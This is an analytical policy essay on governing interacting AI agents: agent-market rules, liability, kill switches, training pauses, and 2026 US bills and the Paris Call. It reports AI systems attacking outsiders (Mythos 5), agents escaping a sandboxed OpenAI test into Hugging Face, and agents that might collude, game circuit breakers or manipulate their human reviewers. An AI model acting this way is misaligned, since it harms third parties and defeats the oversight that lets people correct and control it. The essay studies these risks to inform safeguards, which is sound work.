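Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in July 2026. Its developer had never wanted this, so better alignment with the developer could have prevented the attack. Such alignment would not help with the ten firms that each gained by dropping a safety check, because their agents were already doing what the owners wanted. Those firms would need agents that also refuse to harm other people. Such agents would reduce both dangers, but anyone who buys one gives up profitable actions that a competitor's agent will still take.

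Careful agents may also lose customers to careless ones because safety checks use computing power and take time, as Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but admit that this is difficult because it isn't always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

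Shutdown switches have a similar limit. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of US congressman Ted Lieu, describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or stop them. Such a switch is a sensible precaution against a single runaway system that has not yet copied itself elsewhere. But suppose that agents from five developers are driving a market into a crash. Each developer can stop only its own agents, none can see the whole market, and the first to act leaves its customers with half-finished trades. Tomašev and colleagues argue that to stop a whole group, overseers need to track every subtask that one agent passes to another. They also need a safe way to restart everything after a false alarm.

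### A market with rules for agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents. For a financial report, for example, one agent could collect company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, although none could do the whole job. If enough agents with different skills could find one another, the network might be able to do almost any mental work, even though no developer had built or tested it as a whole. The researchers therefore want rules for the market in which agents hire and pay each other, as well as safety standards for each agent.

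Suppose a hospital's agent wants to buy medicine from a supplier's agent. Under the proposal, each agent has an identifier that nobody can forge, and a registry links it to a verified owner. If the supplier's agent creates a helper, the helper's identifier leads back to the same company. Every transaction goes into a log in which each entry contains a code calculated from the previous one, so nobody can secretly change an old entry. The supplier's agent leaves a deposit, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. A small program pays the supplier only if the delivery meets the agreed terms. If checking the terms requires judgement, another AI system would have to do it, and that system would need protection from manipulation.

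The deposit has to be large if cheating is hard to detect. Each of the ten firms made a net gain of $2 million by dropping its safety check. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the deposit has to exceed $20 million for the expected loss to outweigh that gain.

Liability can have the same effect without a deposit. A firm that drops the check gains $3 million, loses $1 million itself and costs the other nine firms $9 million. If those firms could recover all their losses, dropping the check would cost the firm $10 million in total, so it would keep the check. If they could prove only a fifth of their losses, the total would be $2.8 million, and the firm would still gain by dropping it. Liability deters the firm only if the others recover more than about 22 percent of their losses, and identifiers and logs would help them do so.

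Liability is harder to assign when many agents contribute to an accident and none is fully responsible. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, under which a firm can be held liable without anyone identifying which employee was at fault. This would suit a group of agents with one owner. But if the agents belong to 50 owners and work together only for a single job, there is no firm to sue unless the law creates something like one. Compulsory insurance could at least compensate the victims, and insurers could charge more for agents with weak safeguards.

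Fees could discourage agents from flooding a market with actions that cost them almost nothing. If each message cost a hundredth of a cent, a buyer who sent 100 messages would pay one cent, while an agent that sent a million would pay $100. A non-refundable deposit of $2 per reservation would discourage AI assistants from reserving tables at every restaurant in town.

If activity still accelerated dangerously, circuit breakers might first raise fees or slow the connections of the fastest agents, then halt everything inessential until people had examined the cause. Stock exchanges have tried such halts with mixed results. A five-second pause helped end the flash crash of 2010. But in January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 percent fall. The markets hit that limit on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule. Many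 observers thought the rule had made investors rush to sell before trading stopped.

AI agents might learn to do the same, or to keep their activity just below the limit. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep the exact triggers secret and vary them. They would also search records for signs of collusion, such as circular payments or suspiciously similar prices. They acknowledge that many of their proposals still need to be developed in practice.

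### Testing models in groups

Testers can't try every combination of agents. With 100 kinds of agent, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. Testers could instead release a mixed population of agents into a simulated economy and look for crashes, collusion or a sudden jump in what the group can do. The fishing and pricing experiments described earlier were small versions of this, mostly with a few agents at a time.

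*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls a simulated economy "impermeable" if it is sealed off from the real one and "permeable" if the two can affect each other. It suggests that agents for high-risk sectors may first need to be tested in a sealed economy. This is safer but less realistic, and the economy may not stay sealed. In a locked-down OpenAI test, for example, agents broke into Hugging Face.

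In a permeable economy, people could approve important actions before they took effect. But a reviewer who spends two minutes on each decision can handle only 240 in an eight-hour day, so agents making 100,000 such decisions a day would need more than 400 reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the people checking it.

### Who could enforce the rules?

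The Australian government commissioned a report on how organisations can manage agents that interact. In it, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, classify deployments by who has authority over the agents:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls them all, as when an insurer uses several agents to process claims.
- Under federated governance, several organisations use a shared platform and agree on its rules, but each can control only its own agents.
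- In open environments, such as the public internet, nobody is in charge of the whole.

On its own, the insurer can prevent some mistakes by limiting how much an agent may pay out, recover from others by reversing wrong payments, and check regularly that both safeguards work. All of this depends on basic infrastructure such as logs and identifiers, and the insurer can provide less of it alone as its agents move into more open settings. On a shared platform, it would need other companies to keep compatible logs, and on the open internet it would need public systems for identifying strangers' agents.

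Reid and colleagues think companies can adapt many of the methods they use to manage people. For example, no agent should be able to both request and approve a payment. But the threat of dismissal doesn't deter an agent, and a thousand copies of one agent can all make the same mistake at once.

Few organisations have much experience with any of this. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely designed their agents to coordinate with one another. The main exception was programming, where one agent often gave parts of a job to several other agents. Agents that dealt with the public mostly had narrow tasks and strict limits. However, consumers had started using their own agents as customers, so some companies may already be dealing with these agents without having planned to.

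### What would a pause change?

A verified pause in training more capable models would give researchers time to improve alignment before anyone built a system they could not stop. It would also suspend the race between developers, provided each could see that the others had stopped.

A pause in training would do less to prevent a catastrophe caused by interaction than one caused by losing control of a single system. Existing agents would keep trading and negotiating, and companies would probably use the idle training chips to run more of them. A company that had used half its chips for training could double its number of agents. But regulators would have time to set up registries and liability rules before the agents became more capable.

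A pause also requires something that inspectors can measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals and recommends a threshold of computing power above which developers would face strict oversight. International overseers would supervise audits of these developers' models, information security and management. Inspectors can measure computing power fairly well, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. But the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take about a ninth as many in two years.

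The end of a pause could be dangerous too. If every developer may train models up to the threshold, those behind can catch up while the leader waits. In the race model, a leader with hostile rivals can take only as much care as its lead allows, so a pause that erased the lead would make the next stage riskier. A lasting speed limit, like the common rule in Gan's model, would avoid a sudden restart. But countries would have to accept inspections indefinitely and agree on how to respond if one cheated.

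Treaties could also limit interaction directly. Two nuclear powers could agree never to let AI systems retaliate automatically, which would rule out one version of Critch's Flash War. Such a promise would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because an inspector can count the machines in a data centre, but the owner can change the software after the inspector leaves.

### One project or many?

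The remedies conflict most over how many developers there should be. If the leading companies and countries merged their work into one project, they would no longer race one another. But the project would be a single point of failure, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. Spreading AI widely makes it harder for anyone to dominate, but gives more developers a chance to make a fatal mistake.

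Suppose a single project has a 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI and, if it avoids that, a 10 percent chance that its leaders will use the AI to seize power. The total risk is 14.5 percent. Now suppose there are five rival developers, none strong enough to seize power, and each has an independent 3 percent chance of a disastrous loss of control. The chance of at least one such disaster is about 14.1 percent, almost the same total risk, even though each developer is less likely to lose control than the single project.

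These figures are invented, and the second total leaves out wars between the five systems' owners. Still, the figures show that the choice depends partly on how much people would trust the single project's leaders, which alignment research cannot answer. Some people hope that rival systems will check one another. That would strengthen the case for many developers, but only if the systems did not collude.

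Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe dealings between agents more easily than they can understand one system's internal reasoning. The Hugging Face incident suggests that observation may not be enough, since some of OpenAI's staff came across signs of the agents' messages before the attack but missed their significance.

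A market of many agents also needs some central power. Tomašev and colleagues want limits to stop any agent, owner or group of agents from acquiring too much power or computing capacity. Somebody has to enforce those limits, keep the registry and operate the circuit breakers. If a company, a government or the agents themselves took over these controls, they could switch off the safeguards or use them against everyone else.

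One compromise would be to let only a few closely inspected developers train the most powerful models, but let many companies use them. This would reduce the number of places where a dangerous system could originate without giving one company all the customers. But it would not end the race between the remaining developers, and agents built on the same few models would share many flaws. Another compromise would be a joint project in which several governments each held a veto. The vetoes would make abuse harder but might delay an emergency shutdown.

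Some of these choices are easier to reverse than others. A government that allows only one developer can license a second later, although a project that had already used its AI to entrench itself might not allow this. A government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, even if they have removed its safeguards. This is a reason to be cautious about releasing the most dangerous models, but it applies less to weaker ones. Critch's preferred remedy of supporting industries that serve people could be useful under either arrangement.

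### Where policy stood in early December 2026

The US Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

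Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), her office's summary of the July version, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A thousand agents built on smaller models would fall outside that definition, however dangerous they were together.

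Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had warned of "rogue collusive AI agents" in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). But approval would apply to one model at a time, so it would address interaction only if the approval tests included other developers' agents.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight, which might allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Violators would face civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Representative Sara Jacobs's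 office. Hashim and colleagues consider delay the bill's biggest problem, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Emergency powers to halt a model would come almost immediately.

The limits on growth could slow the race, but only among developers that US law can reach. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability would fit an attack like the one by Mythos 5, but it fits the case of the ten firms poorly because their agents did exactly what the owners intended. Hashim and colleagues' comparison gives no indication that any of the three bills would require testing different companies' models together.

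California, New York and Illinois already have AI laws that deal with transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the California and New York laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the harm comes from a "single incident". That could include a sudden crash caused by many agents, but not damage that accumulates over thousands of separate transactions. An earlier federal draft left out the phrase, which would make it easier to cover slow harm.

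Outside the United States, the main new agreement was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed at first, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, remained open to others. By 10 November, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026), although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

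The developers that signed the declaration promised to disclose known risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and maintain ways to shut down models within their control. These commitments mostly concern individual models. The provision closest to addressing interaction is a plan for rapid alerts to prevent "cascading systemic risks", through which companies and governments would share information about serious incidents. That could help if agents from several developers were involved in the same emergency. But the declaration sets no common limit on risk, and it cannot end a race when some of the main competitors have not joined.

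The United Nations could bring in the countries missing from Paris. Its Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September, and the Paris declaration lists that meeting among the efforts that helped prepare for cooperation. A global framework agreed through the UN could cover both dangers, but its terms would determine whether it covered interaction between systems.

### The case against regulation

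Opponents of strict rules worry most about falling behind. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the administration's strategy of removing obstacles to win the AI race, particularly against China. But by December the administration had become stricter in practice. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to approving models, and that a White House task force had told developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

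Regulation that lets a rival win can harm a country's interests and still make the world safer. Suppose an American developer leads a Chinese one by 0.3 in the race model, and each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. Without regulation, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If US law forces it to choose 0.8, the Chinese developer can win with a safety level just below 0.5. The United States then loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls to about 50 percent. An official who thought a Chinese victory would be catastrophic would still oppose the law. The model assumes that both developers are equally good at taking precautions, which may not be true.

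Another objection is that laws become outdated too quickly. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and leaving them unchanged won't work. He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers accountable for real-world results. Such verifiers could adapt faster than Congress, but if developers choose and pay them, they may compete by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis.

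Regulators may also lack the staff to do what the law requires. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a requirement to test every advanced model works only if the testing agency can keep up with new releases. An understaffed agency would have to delay useful products or approve them after a superficial check. The institute adds that there are only about five leading developers, so the government might be able to test their models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. Government testing would not work for agent markets, which could involve thousands of companies.

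Strict rules could also concentrate power, since a large company can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a startup. A licensing requirement meant to prevent one dangerous system might then leave licensed companies with fewer competitors. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by applying the most expensive rules only to the largest developers, though small companies can also release dangerous agents.

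Detailed regulation of interaction may be premature. Reid and colleagues found few organisations that deliberately connect their agents, and lawmakers could easily ban useful arrangements or protect against the wrong failures. This is a good reason to test market rules on a small scale before imposing them on everyone. It is a weaker argument against requiring identifiers and logs, which would probably be much harder to introduce once millions of anonymous agents were doing business with one another.
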